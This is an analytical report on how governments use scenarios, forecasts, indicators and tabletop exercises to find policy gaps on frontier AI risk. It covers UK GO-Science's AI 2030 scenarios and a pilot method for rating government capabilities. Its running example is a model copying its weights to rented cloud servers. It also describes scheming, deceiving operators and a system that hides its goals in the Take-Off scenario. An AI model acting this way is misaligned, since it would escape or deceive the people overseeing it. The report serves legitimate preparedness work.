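# Using scenarios, forecasts, indicators and tabletop exercises to find policy gaps on AI risk

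## How scenarios, forecasts, indicators and exercises are used to find policy gaps

Governments prepare for emergencies such as floods, pandemics and cyberattacks by writing scenarios, estimating how likely each one is, watching for early signs and rehearsing their response in tabletop exercises. Over the past few years, government offices and research institutes have applied the same methods to artificial intelligence, especially frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They aim to find policy gaps, which are laws, powers, responsible bodies, plans, sources of information or skills that a government would need and does not have. Such gaps are easy to overlook before an emergency because no one has yet tried to use what is missing.

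Suppose a company has trained but not yet released a frontier model, and the model copies itself onto computers rented from a cloud provider. A model is a very large file of trained parameters (its weights), so a copy that reaches enough suitable hardware can run without the company's help. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how much planners can learn without knowing how likely it is. They can ask who would detect it if it happened today, which agency would be responsible and whom that agency should consult, and what legal power anyone would have to stop the model.

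The case is an example of loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, advises developers to pay particular attention to channels through which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) could copy a model's weights.

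### The four tools

A scenario is a structured account of one plausible future, written to test plans rather than to predict. Scenarios widen the range of futures that officials consider. For the escaped model, the writer has to decide details that the phrase "loss of control" leaves open, such as whether the company notices within an hour or a month, whether the rented computers are in the same country, and whether there is one copy or four hundred. Each choice affects which people and laws are involved. Once the details are fixed, officials can run a stress test, which checks how an existing law or policy would perform under a demanding scenario. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) suggests that policy teams ask, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?"

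The same office excluded estimates of likelihood from its scope. This is a limitation because readers can mistake a vivid scenario for a probable one. The choice of scenarios can also mislead. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 National Planning Scenarios that the US government drew up in the mid-2000s concerned terrorism. The list of capabilities that officials derived from them was also weighted toward terrorism.

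A forecast is the probability that a clearly defined event will happen by a stated date. People can use forecasts to compare how likely different futures are, and can later check how accurate the forecasters were. "Models will escape" is too vague to be a forecast, but "A frontier developer will confirm before 1 January 2028 that one of its models ran on outside computers without permission" can become one once somebody attaches a probability. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. Judging a forecaster's skill takes many such results, and the catastrophes that governments worry about most supply few or none. Officials also need more than a forecast to plan a response, because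 learning that the chance is 4% rather than 1% does not help them work out whom to contact.

An indicator is something observable that people track over time to see whether a risk or scenario is getting closer. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes seven indicators for loss of control. They include deception, manipulation of human operators, and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to comply. Near-misses could also serve as indicators. The US agencies define a near-miss as an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

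An indicator becomes useful for policy when officials attach a trigger to it, a level agreed in advance at which they will take a stated action. For example, the government might open an emergency line to the large cloud providers after the third reported near-miss in a quarter. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want technical staff and executives to agree on their responses before the readings reach a critical threshold. This seems right, since people argue harder about a threshold once acting on it costs money. But an indicator covers only what somebody thought to measure, and deception is hard to count because a model that deceives well leaves fewer cases to find.

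A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants take roles and decide how to respond to a simulated crisis. It runs in turns, each of which opens with new information about the crisis. The exercise exposes gaps when participants want to use tools or plans that don't exist. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions at RAND, a US research organisation, in which officials, former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. They faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source, which turned out to be the work of AI agents under nobody's control. The players saw the attack as an act of war if China was responsible, but wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks if runaway agents were. They could hardly do both, so they asked for a way to attribute an attack quickly. They also wanted a plan, people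 who could analyse a model quickly, and ways to shut down particular systems without shutting down all of them.

Tabletop exercises can reveal policy gaps without a probability estimate. But participants can list only what they find lacking in the crisis they are given, and a two-hour conversation does not test whether a shutdown switch works.

### From scenario to fix

Planners get the most out of these tools by using them in a cycle. They write scenarios, attach forecasts and indicators to them, rehearse a crisis, record the gaps, assign someone to close each gap, and start again. For the escaped model, the cycle might begin with a scenario in which copies run in two countries. Forecasters estimate how soon a model could do this. Testers track how well current models perform each step, such as opening an account with a cloud provider and paying for it. Officials then rehearse the crisis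 and might discover that nobody in the room has a contact at the provider.

An after-action report records what an exercise showed and what needs fixing. At RAND, notetakers write down the discussion, including needs that participants imply but don't state. Analysts then sort the notes into the judgements that decisions depended on, the government capabilities that participants wanted, such as being able to cut off a model's computing power in a crisis, and the playbooks they lacked. A playbook is a prepared plan that sets out who does what in a given kind of crisis. Organisers may also learn from the work before and after the event. The findings in CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), on a US cyber exercise, come partly from problems met during the design and partly from questionnaires and meetings afterwards.

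Some items on the resulting list are no-regret measures, which help in most of the scenarios considered and do little harm in any. RAND's players put stronger cyber defences for critical infrastructure in this class, because they would want them whoever had attacked. Protecting model weights looks like another such measure, because the same safeguards help prevent both a model's escape and its theft. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends it to governments. Such protection does nothing for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can already download, run and modify.

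The cycle is most likely to fail at the point of assigning fixes. An after-action report doesn't oblige anyone to act, and a gap with no one responsible for it and no deadline will probably appear again in the next report. Repeating the cycle also matters because scenarios become outdated. The US planning scenarios continued to shape the official list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* is an example of an exercise and a plan informing each other. The agency ran two exercises on AI security incidents to inform a playbook, and used the second to test a draft of it. A separate research literature examines whether officials make better decisions after such work.

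### Kinds of policy gap

If the British and American governments were asked the questions about the escaped model in late 2026, their answers would be incomplete in several ways.

Detection is hard mostly because governments lack information. The developer holds the logs of its own machines, and the cloud provider sees only a paying customer. A government sees neither unless one of them reports. Lawmakers have begun to close this gap. Mengesha and colleagues report that reporting duties have applied in California since January 2026 and in the European Union since August, and that New York's follow in January 2027. The US agencies' guidance also has a heading for notifying government, but all ten of its practices are voluntary. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that British ministers tabled an amendment on 19 October to help government learn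 how AI cyber incidents occur, with detailed rules to follow. None of these measures helps if the developer has not noticed that its model is gone.

It can be hard to decide which agency should lead the response. The obvious British candidate is the National Cyber Security Centre, which leads the country's defence against cyber threats. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives state actors, criminals, "hacktivists" and insiders as examples of the sources of those threats. A model acting on nobody's orders doesn't fit well into any of these groups. The US agencies define a cybersecurity incident as one where a computer system or its information is the target, and a control incident as one where the AI system is the source. The two often overlap, but a model that rents servers with its developer's money and breaks into nothing might be only a control incident. If an outsider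 tricked the model into copying itself, the agencies would not treat the copying as primarily a control incident. An agency could therefore spend the first day of the crisis working out whether it was in charge. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* says policymakers also lack a shared understanding of what "loss of control" concretely means, which adds to the confusion.

An agency that takes charge may still lack the power to act. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Members of the House of Lords proposed similar powers, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported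 that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems. These are proposals, and the bill was still in the Lords in October. Even if Parliament passes them, a British order would not by itself switch off a rented computer in another country.

Some policy gaps are missing laws about what private parties owe one another and the public, rather than missing government powers to act. If the escaped copy damages a hospital's records, for example, somebody has to decide whether the developer, the cloud provider or nobody pays. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

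Technical skill is also scarce in government. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI and that the US government is trying to catch up. This shortage affects how governments can use their powers. A minister may have the legal power to cut off the model, but if staff cannot identify it among a provider's customers, the minister has to either close the whole data centre or do nothing.

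In a statement to Parliament on 12 October, the UK's AI minister confirmed that the government was still developing its plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The minister listed three bodies involved in the work but did not say which would lead in a crisis. In the United States, slides from a federal workstream set out the aim of building AI incident response into existing emergency doctrine (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) had already used loss of control as one of three scenarios to examine how the federal government could detect and prepare for AI emergencies.

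A plan also has to allow for its own failure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. When control can't be regained, a shutdown procedure is useless and only resilience built beforehand can help.

Distinguishing the kinds of gap is useful because their remedies differ so much. A prime minister can name a lead agency in a letter, but a new emergency power needs legislation, and hiring staff who understand frontier models takes years. Closing one gap may also achieve very little while the others stay open, as with the minister who has the power but cannot find the model.

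### Predict then act, monitor and adapt

These methods are much older than concern about AI risk. Prussian officers were playing war games on maps with umpires in the 1820s. In the 1950s Herman Kahn and others at RAND wrote scenarios of nuclear war, and in the early 1970s planners at the oil company Shell used scenarios to think about a sudden rise in oil prices. In the early 2000s researchers, many of them at RAND, combined scenarios with computer modelling to develop methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty. US defence planners, bank supervisors and Dutch flood planners now use versions of this approach.

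Most official risk planning follows what critics call a "predict then act" approach. Planners list the risks, estimate the likelihood and impact of each, and prepare first for those with the highest expected harm (likelihood multiplied by impact). Lempert and Miro explain in *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)* that such methods work well when uncertainties are small. For example, an engineer with a century of river records can sensibly size a flood wall this way.

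AI makes the first step of this approach difficult. In a hypothetical case, two experts agree that an escaped model would cost £50 billion, but one puts the chance in a given year at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is £500 million a year on the first estimate and £5 million on the second, so the choice of estimate determines whether the risk is ranked first or left off the list. Disagreement on this scale is plausible because experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude, and new AI capabilities can appear abruptly.

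This is deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even the range of outcomes. The definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also covers disagreement about how the parts of a system interact and how to value the results. More data may not settle these disagreements in time.

Official cut-offs make it even easier to miss a risk that nobody can estimate. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years ahead or rarer than about once in 100,000 years. Even a correct ranking can mislead about the details. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came was a different disease, and the preparations had not allowed for people who spread it without symptoms.

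The alternative, "monitor and adapt", starts from the response. Planners consider many futures, look for measures that would work reasonably well across them, and agree in advance on the signs that would make them change the plan. A government that has no idea how likely an escape is could still name a lead agency now and collect the cloud providers' emergency contacts. It could also draft a shutdown order and hold it until an indicator reached its trigger. Some frontier developers have adopted a private version of this approach, known as if-then commitments, in which they commit to stated safeguards if tests show that a model has a particular dangerous capability.

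RAND, which did much to develop monitor and adapt, blames the older approach for "hubris and myopic overconfidence among experts". That is a little unfair, because monitor and adapt still requires some prediction. Money is limited, so somebody has to choose which futures to prepare for. Mengesha and colleagues, who pilot a matrix that rates government capabilities against crisis scenarios, concede that even if planners give their scenarios no weights, they weight them implicitly by choosing which ones to include. Governments may also disagree about where a trigger's threshold lies or whether events have crossed it.

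The more serious worry, which I think remains unanswered, is that the signs may come too late for adapting to work. The abruptness that makes AI hard to forecast could also make the warning short. Work on the measures that take longest to build therefore has to start before a trigger is reached.

Governments can use both approaches together. The UK now supplements its ranking of risks with a National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 examined 23 of the government's capabilities for responding to emergencies. Because the national register classes AI as a chronic risk rather than an acute one, Mengesha and colleagues regard this assessment as the UK's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. No body is yet responsible for working out, across departments, what such a crisis would require.

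## The UK government's AI 2030 scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which gives scientific advice to ministers and officials, has written two sets of five scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030. It wrote the first set in 2023 and updated it in June 2026. The office wants departments to stress-test their policies against the scenarios.

### How the office built the first set

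GO-Science worked quickly because it needed material for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes a method that drew on more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government.

Desk research and workshops produced a list of 27 uncertainties, such as how far AI systems would act on their own and whether computing power would run short. The office grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", its term for highly uncertain factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI. These were capability (what AI systems can do), access (who controls them and who can use them), safety, use, and global cooperation.

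The office then reduced each uncertainty to two extremes. For example, low capability meant systems that respond to prompts under human oversight, while high capability meant systems that set their own goals and improve themselves. It admitted that this was unrealistically simple, but it limited the five uncertainties to 32 possible combinations.

The office cut that number down using morphological analysis, in which analysts compare outcomes two at a time. If two outcomes cannot plausibly occur together, the analysts delete every future that contains both. The grid below applies the method to three of the five uncertainties. "Fits well" marks the pairs that GO-Science's experts thought most coherent. The pair marked "ruled out" is only an illustration.

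| | Controlled access | Open access | Less safe | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower capability | possible | fits well | fits well | possible |
| Higher capability | fits well | possible | fits well | possible |
| Controlled access | – | – | possible | possible |
| Open access | – | – | fits well | ruled out |

Three uncertainties with two outcomes each give eight futures. Ruling out the combination of open access and safer systems removes two of them (one with lower capability and one with higher) and leaves six. The first excluded pair removes a quarter of the futures however many uncertainties there are, so it would remove eight of GO-Science's 32. Later exclusions may remove fewer because some of the futures they rule out are already gone. Three or four exclusions would therefore be enough to get close to the 13 combinations that survived. The experts voted on the 13 to help choose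 a final five that were diverse and interesting, and GO-Science wrote a narrative for each.

The method is fragile because one mistaken exclusion can remove a quarter of the possible futures. The 2023 experts don't seem to have been too strict, though. They thought high capability fitted best with controlled access, but one of the five final scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, combined the top capability score with the most open access. The other four were AI Disrupts the Workforce, AI "Wild West", Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge and AI Disappoints.

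Each narrative ended with implications for policy, some of which were policy gaps. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers build highly capable agents that other people then adapt. Rules aimed only at the original developer would miss those people, so GO-Science suggested that laws might have to cover any developer or user, and that governments consider ways to track models or shut them down after release. In Knife's Edge, a company launches a system too general for anyone to test fully, and GO-Science concluded that developers should work out well in advance how to recall and contain such systems. It also listed AI skills and international cooperation as low-regret areas, but these are so broad that almost any set of scenarios would support them. The points about recall and shutdown were more useful, and Parliament was still debating emergency shutdown powers three years later.

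### The 2026 update

The Government Office for Science developed the second set with the AI Security Institute (the government's AI testing body) and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It kept the method and most of the uncertainties from the first set but rewrote every scenario. The scenarios follow three technology trajectories. By 2030, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks (trajectory 1), matches most humans at most of them (trajectory 2), or outperforms experts at virtually all of them (trajectory 3). The office scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties.

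| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI causes less disruption than people expected. Open Frontier has the same capability score, but open-weight models nearly match closed ones and attackers generally outpace defenders. In Augmented Growth, the economy booms and people still oversee most work. AI is just as capable in Transformation Economy, but two American companies dominate the market and only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs. In Take-Off, the leading system outperforms experts and hides its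 goals from its operators, who are too caught up in an arms race to investigate properly.

The scores are rough. Slow Burn gets 3 for access in its narrative and 2 in the report's annex.

Several of the changes corrected weaknesses in the first set. In response to peer reviewers' comments, the office separated labour displacement from adoption, because the old category had combined how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. The new Augmented Growth scenario makes the set more balanced, since the 2023 set deliberately left out favourable futures. AI Disappoints became Slow Burn because the office now thought AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively. The office also raised the bottom of the capability scale, so a score of 1 now means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

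The office seems to have made a mistake by merging Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off. It did so because both covered AI systems that act against their operators' intentions. But the older scenario was about a breakthrough by open-source developers, whereas in Take-Off the main developers have stopped releasing open-weight models. As a result, no scenario in the new set combines very high capability with open access. Open Frontier covers some of the same dangers, but with much weaker systems.

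### How the first set compares with events

The 2023 scenarios were not predictions, but a good set should be wide enough to include what happens, and this one was too cautious about capability. Its low extreme for 2030, a system limited to "call and response", was obsolete by 2026, when the Government Office for Science described systems that already worked with high autonomy. It cited estimates by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, of the length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time. Measured by how long the task takes a person, this rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

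The first set also listed turning points that might occur in 2025 on the way to each scenario. In "Wild West", authoritarian states began to sell cheap and capable AI around the world. Something similar happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs. In "Knife's Edge", a breakthrough in model design eased fears about slowing progress. This partly matched the real advance, which came mostly from new training methods that taught models to reason before answering. In "AI Disappoints", investors pulled out and caused a brief financial crisis, but outside funding for real AI companies grew by more than 200% in 2025. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a shortage of data centres pushed developers towards narrow systems, but in reality they kept building general-purpose agents.

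Events therefore matched parts of several scenarios, as the office had said they probably would. The delay in publishing was a bigger problem. GO-Science dated the report January 2024 but released it in April 2025, so outside readers first saw its turning points for 2025 when a third of that year had passed.

### A worked stress test

This example takes its scenario descriptions from the 2026 set, but the policy and the judgements about it are this report's own.

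Suppose a British law requires every company whose frontier models are used in the UK to report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours. These are incidents in which a model escapes its operators' control or helps someone carry out a major cyberattack. The law will work only if the company learns of the incident, British authorities can enforce the requirement, and the report arrives while the government can still respond.

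In Slow Burn, the duty mostly works. In typical failures, an agent deletes documents or outsiders hijack it, and a developer running the model on its own servers has a fair chance of spotting this. But a market crash in 2028 destroys many start-ups, and a bankrupt company will not report on models that its former customers still run. Hostile states also use AI agents to persuade voters online, which the law doesn't cover because nobody has lost control of a model or hacked anything. Parliament could fix both problems by amending the law.

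In Open Frontier, the reporting duty fails because businesses download and adapt open-weight models, and the original developers can't see what happens next. Criminals remove the safeguards and run cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and they won't report themselves. Many of the models come from Chinese companies over which Western regulators have little influence. The government would still receive reports from companies selling closed models, and the low numbers might falsely reassure officials. To find out about the other incidents, the government would need reports from cloud providers and from the banks, hospitals and power companies under attack.

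In Take-Off, it is clear whom to ask for reports, because the leading American developers have joined a single partnership with the US government. But the AI system conceals its aims so well that each incident looks isolated and each fix appears to work, so the partnership could obey the law and still report nothing serious. It might also refuse to report, and Britain, which gets only limited access to the best systems months after Washington, could do little about it. Even a prompt and honest report might come too late, because the system already controls critical infrastructure. Britain would do better to test such systems independently before connecting them to anything important, and to keep a way of running essential services without them.

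Extending the duty to cloud providers and infrastructure operators would help in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Take-Off, it would at least give the government some evidence that did not come from the developer. This makes the extension close to a no-regret measure, although smaller firms would bear some of the cost.

The test also suggests using the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones as an indicator. A government could make a short enough delay the trigger for extending the duty. But the Government Office for Science put the delay at only about three months, compared with 18 months in Transformation Economy, so any sensible trigger would probably have been met already.

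### What departments have done with the scenarios

The office says that departments across government have used the scenarios to stress-test policies and that there is regular demand for them. Officials from 13 government bodies joined the workshops for the new set. Mengesha and colleagues, whose pilot rates government capabilities, check their library of AI crises against the new set. When the update came out, Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) listed the questions the office wants policy teams to ask, including what they would need to monitor to know which future was approaching.

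The one detailed example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care. The department assumed that advanced AI would exist and asked how the health and care system would deploy, govern and benefit from it. It chose the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios and extended each further into the future. It then compared their effects on patients, staff, health services, social care and equality. The department interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector to test whether the results were credible, and revised its scenarios accordingly.

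This was careful work, but it seems unwise for a department responsible for hospitals to leave out Open Frontier, a scenario in which hostile actors frequently disrupt critical infrastructure without the most advanced AI. The published account explains the method but doesn't name any policy the department changed or gap it closed. There is good evidence that officials have used the scenarios, but much less that the scenarios have changed a decision.

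### Three design choices

The office didn't say how likely each scenario was. The health department assumed high capability and dropped two scenarios, in effect giving those two no weight without having to defend a number. This tends to happen when scenarios come without likelihoods. Other departments could make different assumptions without defending them either, which would undermine the office's hope that the scenarios will serve as a shared baseline. Whether scenarios should carry probabilities is disputed more widely, but departments could at least record which ones they left out and why.

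The office also kept new UK government policy out of the scenarios. This makes sense because a policy is hard to test in a future that already contains it or a competing one. The drawback is that Britain introduces no new AI policy in any scenario, even in Take-Off, where unemployment rises above recession levels and a deceptive AI controls critical systems. GO-Science called such inaction implausible. Departments that test one policy at a time will also miss how policies interact. For example, a reporting duty might work better if another law protected employees who disclosed incidents.

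The rule is also hard to apply consistently. In Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes countries agree on shared safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, so its government must have acted. A department that used this scenario to test whether Britain should seek such standards would find that Britain already had them.

The 2026 narratives cover social effects less than technology, economics and geopolitics, and mainly under adoption and labour displacement. The Government Office for Science acknowledges this and suggests that departments do more work on subjects such as loneliness, job quality and education. The 2023 narratives each had a section on social context, and the office also ran workshops in which 32 members of the public discussed the scenarios and put safety ahead of capability.

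It also acknowledges that public distrust could hold back adoption even if AI becomes very capable, but none of the five scenarios combines high capability with low adoption. The Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario did, so merging it removed that possibility as well.

### Two other sets of scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four possibilities, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It was written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member countries on policy. The paper covers only what AI systems can do, which it divides into nine abilities such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. It leaves out how companies use AI and whether countries cooperate. Like the British office, it gives no probabilities.

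The OECD paper is more useful than the UK set for examining what would happen if AI stopped improving, because even the UK's Slow Burn scenario assumes substantial further progress. A ministry that expects AI to raise productivity has reason to test its budget against a plateau. But the paper uses evidence only up to October 2025, so a plateau would now begin from a higher level than the paper assumes.

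The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also used morphological analysis. It started with nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations, then excluded the implausible or less relevant ones and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. *The future of AI* presents the five resulting scenarios, which range from a new AI winter (a long slump in progress and investment) to an intelligence explosion.

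CFG was unusually open about what it removed. It excluded futures with an arms race but no AI that can speed up AI research, because it thought governments would not see enough at stake to race. It also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG said this was "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. A set of scenarios built this way can therefore leave out plausible futures.

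CFG's questions are also more precise than the UK's five-point scales. For example, CFG defines a "clear front-runner" as a developer at least one year ahead of its competitors. Forecasters could turn this definition into a question with a deadline, but nobody could say exactly when global cooperation had fallen from 3 to 2. CFG also allows for political responses, including an AI safety agreement between at least 20 countries or regions. This makes its scenarios more believable but less convenient for testing a new policy.

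The three sets broadly agree that progress could slow or accelerate sharply by 2030. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the sets share some experts. Hamish Hobbs drafted the OECD paper, advised on the 2026 UK scenarios and contributed to CFG's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, advised on both the UK and CFG sets.

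## A pilot method for deriving government capabilities from crisis scenarios

GO-Science's scenarios describe how the world might look and leave departments to work out what they would need in it. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues, a small team on the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, tried to make that step systematic. They collected AI crises, listed things a government might have to do about them, and rated items on the list against each crisis. Officials can use such ratings to identify which government capabilities matter most for a goal they choose. The method is more interesting than the ranking it produced, because the team rated too few capabilities to support firm conclusions.

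### Choosing the crises

The team chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. For each class, it fixed three yes-or-no questions in advance and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers.

| Threat class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the AI concentrated in few places? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI begun to improve itself? |
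| Power concentration | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised? Is access to the AI concentrated? |
| AI and cyber | Does someone intend the outcome? Is access to the AI concentrated? Does the AI act without human approval? |

GO-Science used its uncertainties to rule out combinations, whereas Mengesha and colleagues used their axes to avoid collecting the same crisis repeatedly. When several scenarios fitted one combination, they kept the more severe, which skews their library towards catastrophes.

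The choice of axes also limits what the library covers. Intent isn't an axis for loss of control, so the team didn't have to include an escape that an insider arranged, although such a case would call for police as well as engineers. Four classes of eight scenarios should make 32, but the full matrix has 28 columns and one of the paper's comparisons covers 29, so some combinations apparently have no scenario.

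### Rating a government capability

The method defines a government capability as a function applied to a target. "Contain" is a function and "compute" is a target, so "contain × compute" means being able to cut off the computers that a dangerous system runs on. The team listed 65 such pairs.

For each pair and each scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, called gates. A capability is applicable (A) if the scenario creates a need for it. If it doesn't, the rater leaves the rest of the cell blank. A capability is deployable (D) if a generally competent government could improvise it in time, without specific preparation. It is necessary (N) if it has no realistic substitute, so that the response would fail without it or without other measures that depend on it.

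The rater then gives two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) is 1 if the result looks no different from doing nothing, 2 if the capability partly helps, and 3 if it changes the course of the crisis on a main objective. Externalities (X), or side effects, score 1 if the measure requires only money and effort, 2 if the side effects are significant, and 3 if they are severe, meaning they last for years after the measure ends or fall on people who faced little of the risk. Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 for a national or systemic crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for an existential one.

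These ratings depend on when the government acts. The team divided each scenario into points in time. At each point, starting from the earliest, raters asked whether the need had arisen, whether a good-faith government would know it should act, and whether the measure could reach its target. They scored the capability at the first point where all three answers were yes. Suppose a model copies itself to a cloud provider on Monday and the provider notices on Wednesday. The need for a cut-off arises on Monday, but the rater scores the capability as of Wednesday because nobody could have ordered the cut-off sooner. To decide whether a government could improvise the cut-off, the rater looks at the last moment before further delay would make it less effective or more harmful.

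Raters also assume that whatever a capability depends on is missing and that whatever it hands over to is in place. These assumptions help them judge each capability separately, but they also affect the results considerably.

### The decision rules, with a small example

A decision rule turns the ratings into priorities. With n scenarios, the no-regret score of a capability c is

no-regret(c) = |{s : A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2}| ÷ n

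where s stands for a scenario and the bars mean "the number of". In words, it is the share of scenarios in which the capability applies, at least partly helps and has no severe side effects. The other rules change the conditions inside the brackets.

Here is an invented matrix with three capabilities and four scenarios. D or N appears where the capability passes that gate.

| | Escaped model (S = 3) | Engineered pathogen (S = 2) | Attack on power grid (S = 1) | AI-assisted coup (S = 2) |
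|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise a lead agency | E 2, X 1, N | E 2, X 1, D, N | E 2, X 1, D | E 2, X 1 |
| Cut off computing power | E 3, X 2, N | not applicable | E 3, X 3 | E 3, X 2, N |
| Warn the public | E 1, X 2, D | E 2, X 2, D, N | E 2, X 1, D | E 2, X 2, D |

The cut-off would stop the attack on the grid, but its X there is 3 because distant hospitals use the same data centres. It would do nothing about a pathogen that someone has already made. It therefore passes the no-regret rule in two of the four scenarios, the escape and the coup, and scores 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50. The remaining scores are calculated the same way.

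| Rule | Conditions | Lead agency | Cut-off | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Load-bearing | N = 1, E ≥ 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Worst-case | N = 1, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The lead agency comes first, or joint first, under every rule except decisive-only, where it scores zero. Worst-case scores can't exceed 0.25 because only one of the four scenarios is existential. The paper also gives a broader insurance rule that also counts global catastrophes (S ≥ 2). None of the rules uses D, which shows what a government has to build in advance. In this example, the government would have to build the cut-off in advance for all three scenarios where the cut-off applies, but it could improvise a public warning in all four.

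### What the pilot found

The team itself, rather than a panel of experts, rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. It ran out of time to complete the full matrix, which would have 65 × 28 = 1,820 cells with up to five judgements in each. The team also tried using language models as raters, but says that someone would first have to check the models against expert judgement.

Institutional mobilisation (roughly the lead agency in the example) and joint action with other countries, both forms of coordination, scored highest under most rules. Under the decisive-only rule, institutional mobilisation fell to 0.04, consistent with 1 of the 28 scenarios, and containing a model's deployment rose to 0.32, consistent with 9 of them and the highest score under that rule. Coordination seems to help in most crises but almost never decides the outcome, while containment seems to help in fewer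 crises but matter more in those.

Scenarios of global catastrophe already required nine of the 13 capabilities. Only the worst cases required the other four, which were the containment of compute, models, deployment and infrastructure.

All but one of the 13 generally needed advance preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration, against 38% for biology and 36% for cyber. The difference is plausible because governments already have public health agencies and cyber defence centres but have never had to recapture an AI system. That lack of experience also makes the ratings for loss of control the closest to guesswork.

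The most worrying result is that some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of being ready, all 12 would be ready only about 28% of the time (0.9^12). The authors treat such counts as minimums because they left 52 capabilities unrated. But the counts depend heavily on how strictly a rater interprets "necessary", and a capability can be rated necessary merely because other measures depend on it. A response that lacks one of the 12 might still limit the damage.

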